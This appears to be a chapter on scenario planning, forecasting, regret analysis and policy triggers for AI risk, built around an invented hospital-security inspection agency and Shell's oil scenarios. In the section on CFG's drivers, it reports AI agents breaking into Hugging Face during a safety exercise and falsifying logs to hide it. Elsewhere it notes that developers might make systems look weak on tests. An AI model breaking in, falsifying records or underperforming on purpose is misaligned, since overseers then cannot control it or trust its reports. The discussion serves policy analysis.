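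Sarma and colleagues doubt that agencies will combine forecasts and scenarios unless senior officials direct them to. That seems right, because scenario writers and the people who run forecasting panels usually work in different offices, and each group can finish its report without the other.

### A short procedure

The following steps take a small group about two days, not counting waiting time. At the start, the planner has chosen the scenarios, but the forecasters haven't read any storylines.

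1. **Define the scenarios so that every future fits exactly one.** Give three colleagues ten short descriptions of invented futures and ask them to sort these into the scenarios. If a future fits two scenarios or none, change the definitions. It may be necessary to add "something else".
2. **Estimate the broad outcomes first, as counts.** Each forecaster works alone and starts from similar past cases if there are any. Out of 100 futures, the hacking system might arrive before 2038 in 70. Most hospitals might already have fixed their software in 28 of those 70, which leaves 42. In 25 of the 42 the system arrives before 2032, and in 17 it arrives later.
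3. **Check that the probabilities sum to 100 percent.** Here 25 + 17 + 28 + 30 = 100. If the total is wrong, don't scale everything down. Go back to the broad outcomes and find the place where the parts stopped adding up to the whole.
4. **Average the answers and keep the range.** In Tetlock's study, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat about 95 percent of individual hedgehogs, and the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70 percent of foxes. Averaging probabilities that each sum to 100 percent gives a set that also sums to 100.
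5. **Let the forecasters read the storylines, then ask again.** If an estimate has risen, its owner must name the fact or argument that changed it. "I can picture it now" isn't enough, and the old figure then stands.
6. **Write three to five questions for each scenario.** Each needs a date within about two years and a named source that will settle it. The scenario writers propose the questions, and the forecasters write down the chance of "yes" in every scenario, including the ones that the question wasn't written for.
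7. **Update when an answer arrives.** Use the chances from step 6, repeat the check in step 3 and keep the old weights where people can see them. When a result surprises everyone in all the scenarios, the set may lack the future that is actually happening, and no adjustment of the weights will supply it.

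## Testing plans against the scenarios and setting triggers

Once the inspection agency's planners have four scenarios and rough weights for them, they can work out how each option would fare in each scenario. Some options will look sensible in almost every scenario. Others would help in one and waste money in another, so the ministry has to decide what it would need to see before committing to them.

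### Sorting the options in a day

A project on American freight transport provides a procedure that most ministries could copy. Its planners were choosing roads, rail lines and port facilities that would stay in use for decades. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, describe the steps:

- A few days before the workshop, each expert says whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they are.
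- Each expert then receives a brochure about one scenario. The organisers assign scenarios at random but give every group a similar mix of shippers, carriers, officials and others.
- On the morning of the workshop, each group watches a video about its scenario and discusses what the region would need in that future.
- Each expert divides 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that scenario, and vetoes one to three that would be wasteful. They vote with poker chips, explain their reasons and can then change their votes.
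- After lunch the groups compare results and sort the investments.

An investment is robust if it is useful in all or most of the scenarios and wasteful in none. It is contingent if it is useful in some and wasteful in others.

The researchers used a simple rule to classify investments as useful or wasteful. With *n* investments, a useful one gets at least 1/*n* of the group's points, and its share of the points is at least three times its share of the vetoes. A wasteful one meets the same test with points and vetoes swapped. The researchers admit these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but their results held for a wide range of others.

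The inspection agency's workshop might produce these invented results:

| Option | Early arrival | Late arrival | Repaired hospitals | No arrival | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train 40 inspectors now | useful | useful | useful | neither | robust |
| Build the full agency | wasteful | useful | wasteful | wasteful | contingent |
| Replace old hospital software | useful | useful | wasteful | useful | contingent |
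| Hire outside testers on short contracts | useful | wasteful | useful | neither | contingent |

Suppose that in Early arrival the outside testers get 30 percent of the points and 10 percent of the vetoes. With four options, they count as useful if they get at least 25 percent of the points and their share of the points is at least three times their share of the vetoes. They only just qualify, because 30 is exactly three times 10.

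The points only compare the options with each other. Everyone has to veto at least one option, even if all of them are excellent, and give points to something, even if all of them are terrible. The organisers can reduce this problem by adding "do nothing" to the list and printing the cost beside each option.

### What the freight experiments found

Phadnis and colleagues tested the procedure at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency. The experts answered the same questions before each workshop and again after seeing all the scenarios. In the first two workshops, they also answered the questions after working on a single scenario.

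Average confidence hardly changed. At the port it was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 afterwards, on a scale where 0.5 means a coin toss and 1 means certainty. But the experts changed 198 of their 285 judgements, so the increases and decreases in confidence must have roughly cancelled out.

How experts changed their judgements depended partly on which scenario they had worked on. After the morning session at the port, 47 percent of all changes were favourable to the investment, but this rose to 63 percent when the expert's own group had found the investment useful in its scenario. When the group had found it wasteful, 69 percent of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53 percent overall.

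This could mean that the experts had learned something, or that their general advice had drifted towards whichever future they had spent the morning discussing. The second is plausible because they had received their scenarios by chance, and the questions were about the next 30 years, not the assigned scenario. A minister who reads only one scenario from a set could easily be swayed in the same way.

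Experts were less likely to change judgements they had first made with complete certainty. At the port, they changed 37 percent of these after the morning session, compared with 71 percent of all judgements. Part of the gap is an artefact, because someone who is already certain cannot become more confident.

At the federal agency, 27 experts each chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, for a total of 351 recommendations. The least flexible choice was to carry out specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for a type of infrastructure. After the experts saw all the scenarios, the least flexible choice fell from 65 to 50 percent of the recommendations. The second most flexible rose from 12 to 23 percent, and the most flexible rose from 7 to 11 percent.

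These results are more relevant to a ministry than the experiments with business students, because the participants were experienced people advising on real investments. But there was no control group, since the host agencies wanted everyone's advice. A day of talking to other experts without any scenarios might have had the same effect. The questionnaire also pointed out how flexible each choice was, which may have suggested that flexibility was the right answer. And the 351 recommendations came from only 27 people, so they are not all independent of one another.

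The experts used the scenarios only once and were not accountable for their advice. Their preference for flexibility also does not show that they made better decisions, because flexibility is sometimes the worse choice. If a bridge is about to fail, for example, repairing it is better than setting up a flexible fund for bridges.

### Regret, and when probabilities matter

The workshop sorts options into useful and wasteful without showing how much the ministry would lose by choosing badly. A regret table does this. Regret is the difference between a plan's result in a scenario and the result of the best available plan in that scenario. If *U*(*a*, *x*) is the value of plan *a* in scenario *x*, then:

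*R*(*a*, *x*) = max over all plans *b* of *U*(*b*, *x*) − *U*(*a*, *x*)

*Lecture 04*, a set of teaching slides, gives a version of this formula adapted from a 2007 paper by Robert Lempert and Myles Collins. This version measures value as present value, so benefits count for less the later they arrive.

The table below uses invented scores to compare the ministry's three options. It can plan for gradual AI progress by building the full agency, plan for rapid progress by hiring an emergency team now, or follow a staged plan, in which it trains inspectors now and decides on the building later. Higher scores are better, and regrets are in brackets.

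| Plan | Rapid progress | Gradual progress | Stalled progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for gradual: full agency | 2 (7) | 10 (0) | 6 (0) | 7 |
| Plan for rapid: emergency team | 9 (0) | 4 (6) | 1 (5) | 6 |
| Staged plan | 7 (2) | 8 (2) | 5 (1) | 2 |

The staged plan scores within two points of the best plan in each of the three futures, though it is never the best itself. A minister who mainly wants to avoid a serious mistake should choose it.

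A minister who wants the best average result may choose differently. If the chances of rapid, gradual and stalled progress are 20, 60 and 20 percent, the full agency has the highest average, at 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6, compared with 7.2 for the staged plan and 4.4 for the emergency team.

If the chance of stalled progress stays at 20 percent and *p* is the chance of rapid progress, the full agency averages 9.2 − 8*p* and the staged plan averages 7.4 − *p*. The staged plan has the highest average when *p* is between about 26 and 67 percent, and the emergency team has the highest average above that range.

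Probabilities therefore matter most near those two crossing points. Two experts who put the chance of rapid progress at 30 and 60 percent should recommend the same plan, while two who put it at 20 and 30 percent should recommend different plans, even though their estimates are much closer. Before paying for a better forecast, a ministry can check whether any plausible answer would change its choice.

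The crossing points also depend on the scores. If the full agency scored 4 instead of 2 under rapid progress, the first crossing point would move from 26 to 36 percent. An hour spent arguing about what an unfinished agency could do in an emergency may therefore be more useful than another round of forecasting.

Choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest has another flaw: adding a plan nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose someone proposes spending the whole budget on new hospital wards, which would score 13 if AI stalls and 0 otherwise. The best score for stalled progress is now 13, so the staged plan's regret there rises to 8. The full agency's largest regret is still 7, so planners would now choose it, even though the wards plan has a regret of 10 and would never be chosen itself. Planners should therefore remove unserious options before they calculate regrets.

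### Starting from the plan's assumptions

Assumption-based planning starts from an existing plan and looks for what could break it. Researchers at RAND developed the method for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when many military plans depended on a Soviet threat that was disappearing. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps, shown here with invented examples:

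| Step | What the planner looks for | The inspection agency |
|---|---|---|
| Important assumptions | Beliefs about the future that would change the plan if they turned out to be wrong | Hospitals will still be easy to break into in 2035. |
| Vulnerabilities | Plausible events that would make an assumption fail within the planning period | AI tools make it cheap to repair old software. |
| Signposts | Clear signs that an assumption is becoming more or less safe | At least 60 percent of hospitals use software that its makers still update. |
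| Shaping actions | Things the organisation can do to prevent the failure or bring it about | The ministry pays suppliers to repair hospital software sooner. |
| Hedging actions | Things to do now in case the assumption fails | Inspectors also learn to test the systems of schools and water companies. |

The ministry wants hospitals to be safe, so it should be pleased if its own actions mean they no longer need so many inspectors, even though that would make its assumption fail.

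MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. The credit union's managers considered scenarios in which they could not rely on Enron for growth, and they hedged by reducing their dependence on the company. When Enron collapsed in 2001, the credit union survived. This is one success, though, and nobody can say how many organisations hedged against a collapse that never happened.

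The most dangerous assumptions are often ones that nobody has written down. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls them "load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions". To look for changes that might break them, RAND asked experts to imagine that they had heard no news for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before advising on how the Army should operate. Sixteen people began the exercise and 14 finished it. One question was whether the United Nations had become strong enough to enforce its sanctions. This challenged the assumption that the US Army would keep a leading role in peacekeeping.

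The ministry's officials could imagine returning to work in 2038. If someone asked whether hospitals still ran their own computers, the group would see that all four scenarios assume they do. A few large technology companies might be running those computers by then, and a team trained to inspect hospitals could be inspecting the wrong sites.

### Testing a plan in thousands of futures

Robust decision making uses computers to test a plan in far more futures than a workshop could discuss. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the method as a combination of assumption-based planning, scenarios, decision analysis and exploratory computer modelling. Analysts run a model many times with different assumptions and record when the plan misses its goals. They then look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and run it again.

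In a small invented example, the hacking system could arrive in any year from 2028 to 2037, and the share of hospitals with repaired software by then could be 0 to 90 percent, in steps of 10. This makes 100 futures. We assume that a plan fails if the system arrives before enough inspectors are ready and fewer than half of hospitals have repaired their software.

The full agency opens in 2035, so it fails in 35 futures, which cover the seven earlier arrival years at five levels of repair each. A training scheme with inspectors ready in 2029 fails in only five. The analysis also identifies the combination that makes the full agency fail, an early arrival with few repairs. In this method, analysts write the scenarios last because the scenarios describe the conditions in which the plan fails.

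The full agency's 35 percent failure rate depends on which futures the analysts chose to run, so it is not the agency's probability of failing. If they had included arrival years up to 2047, the same 35 failures would have been out of 200 futures. The minister still has to judge how likely the dangerous combination is.

Robust decision making also depends on having a useful model. A water company can reasonably model rainfall and demand even if it doesn't know which climate it will face, but there is no comparable model of how a frightened parliament would respond to an AI attack. Running a bad model ten thousand times would only show what follows from its mistakes, so for AI it is probably best to use the method on narrow questions such as staffing and building times.

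### Choosing signposts that could change the decision

A signpost is an observable sign that one scenario is becoming more likely than another. A trigger is a value of that signpost, set in advance, at which somebody has to act or review the plan.

Dewar and colleagues say that signposts should be unambiguous and hard to fake. Political signposts are often ambiguous. If the United Nations stepped into one conflict, or even three out of four, that wouldn't show that it had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. An Army workshop found fairly clear signs of a change in weapons technology, such as demonstrations followed by weapons in service, but no single event that would show the Army turning away from the rest of the world.

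Shell had more success with a political signpost in the 1980s, when it was considering an expensive platform for North Sea gas. European countries informally limited the Soviet Union to 35 percent of their oil and gas markets, and prices could fall sharply if better relations ended the limit. Shell's planners worked out which politicians and economists might lead a Soviet opening. They identified Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, so Aganbegyan's appointment as Gorbachev's chief economic adviser was a useful sign. Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner, tells this story in a book on the method but doesn't say how many other names were on the list.

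AI signposts are often easy to manipulate. Sarma and colleagues report that the model Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the version it released. OpenAI also funded a mathematics test and had access to most of its problems, which the public learned only when the company announced its score. If a high score could bring in inspectors, a company might instead want its system to look weak. An independent body should run the test, keep the questions private and replace them often.

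A signpost is useful only if some result would change the decision. The survey of hospital software from the previous section is an example. Suppose that training 40 more inspectors costs 15 million euros and would prevent 50 million euros of damage in Early arrival but none in the other scenarios. The training is worth its cost if the probability of Early arrival is above 15/50, or 30 percent.

| June 2028 survey result | Probability of Early arrival | Train 40 more inspectors? |
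|---|---|---|
| No result yet | 25% | No |
| At least 60 percent of hospitals use updated software | 11% | No |
| Fewer than 60 percent do | 37% | Yes |

The survey is worth using as a trigger because a bad result would change the decision. If the training cost 25 million euros, it would be worthwhile only if the probability passed 50 percent, and neither survey result would raise it that far. The ministry might still want the survey for other reasons, but it wouldn't affect this decision.

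A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. If it takes 18 months to train an inspector, a trigger set at the point when amateurs can break into hospitals comes at least 18 months late. An earlier sign gives more warning but also more false alarms, so it should lead to an action that is cheap and easy to undo. It makes sense to wait for stronger evidence before doing something that is hard to undo, such as laying foundations.

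The ministry could put its triggers on one page, with details like these invented ones:

| Signpost | Who checks, and when | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people use AI to break into a copy of a hospital's network | Government testing institute, every three months | One in ten succeeds within a week | The ministry hires outside testers within 30 days |
| Hospitals use software that its makers still update | Health ministry, in June 2028 | Fewer than 60 percent do | The ministry trains 40 more inspectors |
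| The break-in test shows no progress | National audit office, every January | Fewer than one in 100 succeeds for three years running | Spending on the full agency stops unless the minister renews it |

The last row matters because officials rarely volunteer to set a trigger for closing their own programme. Someone outside the ministry should be responsible for checking that trigger.

### RAND's proposed triggers for AI

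Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for rethinking plans that assume AGI is a long way off. One is AI that can complete multiweek software projects without human help. The other is AI that has largely automated more than half of AI research.

If "multiweek" means 80 hours of skilled human work, the software trigger could be met on dates two years apart, depending on the success rate required and how fast task length grows. In the measurements mentioned earlier, AI had reached tasks of about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate by February 2026, and about 3.1 hours at 80 percent by May. The table shows when each figure would reach 80 hours if task length doubled every four or seven months.

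| Required success rate | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | January 2027 | September 2027 |
| 80 percent | December 2027 | early 2029 |

These dates are calculations, not forecasts, but they show why the trigger needs to specify the success rate, the kind of project and who runs the test. Otherwise, two honest officials could disagree for two years about whether the trigger had been reached.

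The research trigger has a different problem, because AI companies hold the evidence. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to measure automation in a standard way, but they recognise that no company wants to be the first to share such figures with regulators and competitors. Until companies have to report these figures, a government could miss the trigger or learn of it only when a company announces it publicly.

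The report's summary recommends concrete triggers for reassessment, but a later chapter warns against "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years, yet none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. The researchers conclude that the right threshold is hard to choose in advance and that the best response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

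This is a good argument against automatic responses, but it also suggests that reassessment alone may not achieve much. Policy might have stayed the same because nobody had agreed beforehand to do anything. One compromise is to attach a default action to each trigger. For example, the ministry hires the outside testers after 30 days unless the minister signs a decision not to and publishes the reasons. The minister can still respond to circumstances, but can't prevent the action by ignoring the trigger.

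Different policies also need different triggers. Job programmes, unlike security measures, can usually wait for actual changes in employment and wages. But as Sarma and colleagues point out, a government needs years to set up retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance. Rising unemployment can therefore trigger benefit payments, but it comes too late to trigger work on the system that pays them.

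### Where CFG's nine drivers stand in late 2026

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published a threshold for each of the nine drivers behind its AI scenarios. These thresholds are a good test of whether anyone could monitor a list of triggers, though CFG did not present them as triggers.

| Driver | Threshold, in short | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful AI agents | Agents reliably do office tasks of more than five steps and roughly match humans on all relevant tests | Partly met; strongest evidence in software |
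| Automated AI research | AI agents could speed up the whole research process at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it | Cannot be known from outside |
| Guardrails against misuse | Guardrails are good enough to prevent misuse that causes more than a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or a 3 percent change in an election | Cannot be known |
| Scalable alignment | A known method robustly keeps AI to its developer's goals, even when humans can no longer judge its work | Very probably not met |
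| Narrow American lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one | Probably met |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all the others | Probably not met; unreleased systems could change this |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10^27 operations | Probably not met; training records would settle it |
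| Escalating US-China rivalry | Both governments have large projects meant to win a decisive advantage through AI | Competition is clear; the purpose is disputed |
| International safety agreement | At least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree binding limits on powerful AI | Not met |

Whether AI agents have met the threshold depends on how strictly one reads it. AI has made fast progress on long software tasks, but an agent that succeeds half the time is not reliable. CFG also requires human-level results on "all relevant benchmarks" but names only two, so a sceptic can always ask for results on another.

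For automated research, reports that AI makes programmers more productive are not enough to establish whether the whole process is three times faster. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, which makes it only about 1.8 times faster.

Some of the evidence on alignment comes from an incident in July 2026. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. OpenAI would presumably have used a robust alignment method if it had one. The incident doesn't rule out that another developer has such a method and is keeping it secret, but that seems unlikely.

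The American lead is harder to measure because it can be wide in one field and absent in another. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel reported by VOA that the United States is still ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. British government researchers found in June that China led in open-weight models. Neither judgement gives the lead in months, which is how CFG defines it.

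Outsiders can roughly check whether a model has met the open-weight threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training by multiplying the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text by the number of pieces it trained on, and then by six. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and trained on 30 trillion pieces would have needed about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less than 2 percent of the threshold. Later stages of training can add to this. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from less computing power, so a downloadable model could become good enough to attack hospitals while the official status was still "not met".

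The rivalry driver depends on each government's motives as well as its spending. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two countries will keep competing while they try to avoid misunderstandings. Outsiders can measure how much each government spends, but showing that the purpose is to gain a decisive advantage is much harder.

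The US and China agreed in September to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This new dialogue falls far short of the agreement CFG describes, because it includes two countries instead of 20 and its published terms don't limit anyone's AI development.

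So CFG's list works better as a shared vocabulary than as a warning system. Several of the most important drivers depend on information that companies hold or on the motives of governments. A ministry that wants to use the list should first replace the thresholds for those drivers with related signs it can observe, such as the results of an independent test of AI agents on research tasks, and accept that these signs will be imperfect.

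### Triggers that nobody owns

The US-China incident channel shows how a trigger can exist on paper without clear instructions for using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. The next talks were due that week in Shenzhen.

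The experts VOA interviewed suggested how the governments could fill these gaps. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at a consulting firm, said each country would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents, and probably appoint technical staff to handle the reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

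Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital on a Saturday night. The hospital thinks it is an ordinary computer failure, the AI company wants its lawyers to check the logs, and the official who could alert the other government is asleep. Each may be acting reasonably, but the warning doesn't arrive until Tuesday. A planner can find such delays by sending a false alarm through the system once a year and timing how long it takes to reach someone with the power to act.

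Dewar and colleagues also point out that the people who write the plan may not be the right ones to watch the signposts. The ministry's planners would be poor judges of a hacking test. But if they hand the job to the testing institute, it will need money, staff and the name of the person in the ministry who must answer its call.

### Thresholds that move when somebody reaches them

People find reasons to change a threshold when respecting it becomes difficult. One of the 25 drivers on CFG's original list was an AI company crossing a line in its own safety policy that should, at least in theory, force it to pause. CFG considered it very uncertain whether the company would find a way to continue anyway.

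Suppose that 11 percent of untrained people pass the ministry's hacking test, just above the trigger of 10 percent. The AI company objects that the test network was older than most hospitals' networks. The company may be right, and the ministry needs a way to correct a flawed test. But if the ministry changes the test every time the result is unwelcome, the trigger will never lead to action.

It can avoid this by agreeing the rules before each round and applying objections only to the next one. The 11 percent then counts, the default action starts, and the institute uses a newer network in the next round, three months later. It should run both the old and new tests at least once to show how much of any fall in the score came from the new network. The company can help improve the test but shouldn't vote on whether the trigger has been reached.

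### Hedging until nothing gets funded

A ministry that tries to prepare for every scenario may spread its budget so thinly that it is ready for none of them. Suppose it divides 50 million euros equally among ten sensible hedges, so each gets 5 million. If the smallest useful training scheme costs 15 million and a programme to replace hospital software costs 20 million, the ministry has paid for a third of one and a quarter of the other.

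Sarma and colleagues describe a related problem with the argument that it is better to prepare too much than too little. Taken to extremes, the argument can justify almost any spending, because someone can always name a catastrophe that the next million might prevent. That money then isn't available for present problems, as when a hospital gets an AI emergency plan instead of two nurses. Scenarios won't include this kind of harm, and it is easy to miss because it is spread thinly over many people.

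Flexibility can have the same effect. The most flexible choice in the freight experiment was to set money aside without naming a project. That may be wise for a year or two, but planners who wait for certainty about AI could still be holding the money when the hacking system arrives.

It is usually better to pay for robust options in full before spending anything on the others. With 50 million euros, the ministry could spend 15 million on training inspectors, then 20 million on replacing hospital software, which is contingent but useful in three of the four scenarios. That leaves 15 million for whichever trigger comes first. Each remaining hedge gets a signpost and a named person to watch it, but no money until its trigger is reached.

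## Judging whether the exercise was worth doing

The ministry's planners defined their four scenarios so that every possible future fits one of them, so one is certain to come true however badly they did their work. Suppose that by 2038 no AI system has enabled an amateur to break into a hospital's computers, and the national audit office asks whether the scenario exercise was worth the money. An official could reply that one of the scenarios, No arrival, came true, but that wouldn't show that the exercise was worth the money.

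Even for a looser set of scenarios, a match with later events is weak evidence that the exercise was worth doing. A team that writes enough scenarios will eventually describe something like what happens, and a correct scenario is useless if the minister never reads it. A scenario that doesn't happen can still help. For example, while working on the Early arrival scenario, officials might discover that hiring outside testers takes six months under the ministry's purchasing rules. Fixing those rules would be worthwhile in several futures.

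### What an auditor can check

Four other questions are more useful, provided that somebody keeps records from the start.

| Question | What to record | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Did a decision change? | The minister's preferred option, signed and dated before the workshop | An election or a budget cut may have caused the change. |
| Did the range of scenarios cover what happened? | The earliest and latest dates, the kinds of attack and the likely costs | A range wide enough to cover everything helps nobody. |
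| Did people notice warnings sooner? | The date on which each official first reported a signpost | People remember noticing things earlier than they did. |
| Did participants reason better? | Their answers to unfamiliar problems, before and after | People who enjoyed the day may overrate what they learned. |

Changing a decision doesn't necessarily improve it. The freight planners in the previous section changed most of their judgements, but nobody knows whether their new advice was better. A minister who keeps the original plan after people have tried hard to find flaws in it has also benefited from the exercise, though an auditor will find that benefit harder to measure.

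The exercise can pay for itself even if it rarely succeeds, but the calculation has to include the chance that it does harm. Consultants like to argue that if the exercise costs 300,000 euros and could save the minister from wasting 15 million, a 2 percent chance of doing so covers the cost. That is true only if the exercise carries no risk of harm. If it has a 3 percent chance of preventing a 15-million-euro mistake and a 2 percent chance of causing one, the expected saving is only 150,000 euros, half of what the exercise costs.

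### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

In October 1973 Arab oil producers imposed an embargo during the Yom Kippur War, and oil prices quadrupled. In the standard success story of scenario planning, Shell was ready. Shell (2013) describes its decision makers at the time as "mentally prepared for the worst". The management magazine strategy+business credits the scenarios with alerting Shell's directors not only to the 1973 crisis but also to the 1979 price shock, the 1986 collapse of the oil market and the fall of the Soviet Union.

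*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), by the economist who led the work at Shell, is the fullest account from inside the company. It explains that Shell had been planning from six-year forecasts, which assumed that existing trends would continue. Studies that looked further ahead suggested that oil would soon become scarce enough for sellers to set the terms. The team's first four scenarios, in 1971, gave managers a reasonable range of numbers but didn't help them decide what to do.

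The team then studied each oil-producing country's reserves and how much oil income it could usefully spend. No country had both large reserves and the ability to spend a large income usefully. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves, but it would soon earn more than it could spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground.

In September 1972 the team showed top management six scenarios. In three of them, oil supply was disrupted around 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. They differed in whether companies, governments or nobody dealt with the problem. In the other three, the world had enough oil. The team included these mainly to show managers how much they would have to believe to carry on as usual.

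One of them became known as the "three miracles" scenario. For it to come true, oil companies had to find huge new reserves in every region, producers had to pump as much as their customers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30 percent for each region. If there were only three regions and their chances were independent, the probability of the first miracle alone would be 0.3³, or about 3 percent. The team used these details to make a comfortable story less convincing, although detail usually has the opposite effect.

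The managers seemed impressed, but over the following months Wack's team found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. In 1973 the team tried again with a set called the Rapids, which compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. The team also wrote two "phantom" scenarios that delayed the disruption by five and 15 years, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

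By then the team was sure the disruption would come and unsure only about its timing, its severity and how people would react. The most famous success of Shell-style scenario planning depended heavily on a correct prediction, although the method "has never really been about predicting the future", according to an article in Harvard Business Review (2013).

Wack writes that the events of October 1973 convinced any managers who still had doubts, but the embargo would presumably have convinced them without any scenarios.

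| Question | Evidence from Shell | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did a decision change? | Up to a third of decision centres were preparing before the embargo. Shell also gave its national companies more freedom to respond in their own way. | The figure is Wack's own, and Shell was already less centralised than its rivals. |
| Did the range cover what happened? | Three of the six scenarios in 1972 included a supply disruption. | They placed it in 1975, two years late. |
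| Did people notice warnings sooner? | Shell warned governments before the embargo. | Other oil companies warned them too. |
| Did participants reason better? | Managers around the world shared terms such as "the rapids" and knew why producers might hold back oil. | Shared terms don't show that managers made better decisions. |

Historians have been less impressed than management writers. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, reports that Bretton Fosbrook doubts whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations and thinks Wack's reputation owes a lot to later self-promotion and to colleagues who were good at publicity. Turnbull welcomes this correction but says Wack's own papers show that the forecasts did influence the company.

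People outside Shell also anticipated the oil shock. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, mentions a study from around 1967 in which BP expected OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, to restrict supply. Madureira credits three men with guessing that the shock was coming. Two of them, Wack and his colleague Ted Newland, worked at Shell, but the third, James Akins, was an American diplomat. So careful study of the oil market may have mattered more than the scenario format.

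Shell's profits after 1973 don't settle the question either, because Andersson notes that international oil companies in general made spectacular profits from the higher prices. It would be more useful to know which refineries and tankers Shell decided before October 1973 not to build, and what comparable companies did. The introduction to Wack's article gives one such comparison from 1981. Other companies stockpiled oil after the Iran-Iraq war began, while Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed. Shell benefited from that decision, though a good oil trader might have made it without a scenario.

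The scenarios probably helped some Shell managers act earlier, but there isn't enough evidence to say how much that was worth. A ministry shouldn't expect the same result from a two-day workshop, because Wack's team had years to work on a market that Shell knew extremely well.

### Evidence from other organisations

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 studies that evaluated scenario work. The reviewers, who included Robert Lempert of RAND, found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims often made about its benefits. Only one study had measured the effect on organisations' performance. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis studied British water supply and IT consulting firms and found that those using scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital.

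A link between using scenarios and earning higher returns could arise because successful firms have more money to spend on planning. Suppose that ten large firms each make a 12 percent return and ten small ones make 6 percent, whether or not they use scenarios. If eight of the large firms use scenarios but only two of the small ones do, users average a 10.8 percent return and non-users 7.2 percent. Scenarios would then appear to raise returns by half even though they had no effect.

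*Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) partly avoided this problem by comparing how well firms were preparing for the future in 2008 with their performance in 2015. The better-prepared firms tended to be more profitable and to grow faster in market value. Success in 2015 can't have caused the preparation in 2008, but good management could have caused both. The study also covered corporate foresight in general, which includes much more than scenarios.

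Researchers can deal with this problem by running an experiment in which they assign participants to methods. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), Meissner and Wulf tested students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a treatment sounds better when it is described as saving 200 of 600 patients than when it is described as letting 400 die. A full scenario process reduced the bias, while conventional planning tools did not. But the students had little at stake, and reducing their framing bias in a classroom doesn't show that scenario planning would improve a health ministry.

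Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, narrowed 409 articles to the 137 with useful theory, data or detailed cases. They couldn't combine the results statistically because hardly any of the studies were large. Much of the evidence came from practitioners describing their own projects, which they have an interest in presenting as successful. The review also found no evidence that one way of building scenarios works better than another, so a ministry has little reason to pay extra for a complicated method unless it needs that method for a particular problem.

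Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, ask how scenario planning works instead of whether it does. They look for the mechanism that connects an activity to its result and the conditions that mechanism needs. They illustrate this with cameras in a car park, which may deter thieves who are afraid of getting caught or may remind drivers to lock their cars. Someone who knows which mechanism is at work can better predict whether cameras will help elsewhere.

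The inspection agency's role-play could work similarly. An official who plays an attacker might look for the easiest way in and realise that the ministry has been protecting the wrong computers. That requires a player who knows something about hospital security and a minister who will hear about the result. If either is missing, the game may be only entertainment.

Frith and Tapinos consider only people who take part in workshops and leave out managers who just read the results. This is a serious gap, because most published AI scenarios have far more readers than participants. Frith and Tapinos also distinguish the goal of opening up people's thinking from that of helping them reach a decision. An exercise can achieve one without the other, so the client should say at the start which it wants.

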